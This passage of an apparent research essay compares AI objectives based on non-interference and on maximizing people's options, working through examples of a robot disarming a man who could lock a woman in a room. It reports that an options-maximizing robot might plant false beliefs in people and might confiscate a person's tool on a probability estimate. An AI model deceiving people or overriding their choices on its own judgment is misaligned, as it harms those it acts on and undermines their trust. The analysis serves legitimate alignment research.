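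They also expect, without a formal analysis, that the robot would usually divide resources equally and would follow social norms that help people attain their goals. They think it might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them less able to get what they want, as can happen in games whose equilibria are mostly bad.

Disabling the button and spreading false beliefs both take something from people to give them more of something else. An agent bound only by non-interference can comply by doing nothing, but an agent that maximizes other people's options has a reason to act whenever acting would raise the total. The joint objective that Yang and colleagues tried creates the same kind of incentive. Heitzig and Potham's robot may well be more useful than one that only avoids interference, but it will interfere more.

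### An agent that uses its options to disable others

Suppose Ben owns a tool that can lock doors from the outside. He can attain eight goals with it and four without it. Ann can attain four goals: entering any of three rooms or staying where she is. If Ben locks her in, she can only stay. The acting agent could take the tool from Ben, which would protect Ann's options but reduce his.

The case for protecting Ben's options like anyone else's is that the acting agent may be wrong about him. A robot with permission to disarm dangerous people can also disarm people it has misjudged, or people who are merely in its way. Equal protection requires no judgement about whose goals are acceptable. But under strict non-obstruction, the acting agent may not take the tool even while Ben is turning the lock. Ann's loss doesn't count against the acting agent, because she would have suffered it if the agent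 had done nothing.

Another approach removes harmful goals from the list, as Turner suggested for goals such as torture. If keeping Ann locked in is not on Ben's list, the acting agent can hold her door open without obstructing him. Taking the tool would still obstruct his other goals, such as locking up his bicycle, so this approach favours the more limited remedy. It fails when Ben's goal is harmless, such as moving furniture, and he locks Ann in because she gets in the way. The rewards in Harris and simonsdsuo's maze were random, and A still gained from being able to trap H, so excluding malicious goals would not have removed the incentive. Whoever writes the list can also leave out the goals of people they dislike.

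The remaining approach counts the losses that Ben would cause. Heitzig and Potham's formula does this automatically, since Ann's power depends on how others are expected to behave. Let q be the probability that Ben leaves her free. Ignoring delay, and using an exponent of 2 for individual power, her effective number of goals is 1 + 3q². With ξ = 1, the acting agent does better to leave Ben the tool if

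1/8 + 1/(1 + 3q²) < 1/4 + 1/4

which holds when q is above about 0.75. The acting agent should therefore take the tool if there is more than about a 25% chance that Ben will lock Ann in. This weighs both people's losses, but it also justifies disarming someone who would probably never have hurt anyone. Many people would want evidence of an attempt first.

Estimating q is also difficult because Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so it averages Ben's behaviour over all the goals he might have. It could not tell a peaceful neighbour from a known aggressor with the same tool unless its model of their behaviour accounted for their past conduct. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they leave the question of people's power over one another's power to later work. Their objective also treats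 refusing Ben the tool and confiscating it as equivalent if the results are the same. Measured against inaction, refusing takes nothing from Ben, while confiscation takes away half his goals.

One can also try to prevent any agent from becoming so dangerous. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that training a team only for its task can concentrate power, so that one agent's failure or malice ruins every other agent's reward. They argue for explicitly limiting this concentration. Such a limit doesn't require identifying the dangerous agent in advance, but it also restricts trustworthy agents.

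A narrower rule would protect only options an agent can use without taking options from others. The acting agent could then stop Ben from locking Ann in, but would have to leave him his other uses of the tool. At the charging station, though, A1 can't charge without taking an option from A2, so the rule would protect neither robot's charging, and each could unplug the other. To treat A1's charging differently from Ben's locking Ann in, the rule needs a prior judgement about who is entitled to what, such as a timetable for the socket and Ann's right to leave her room.
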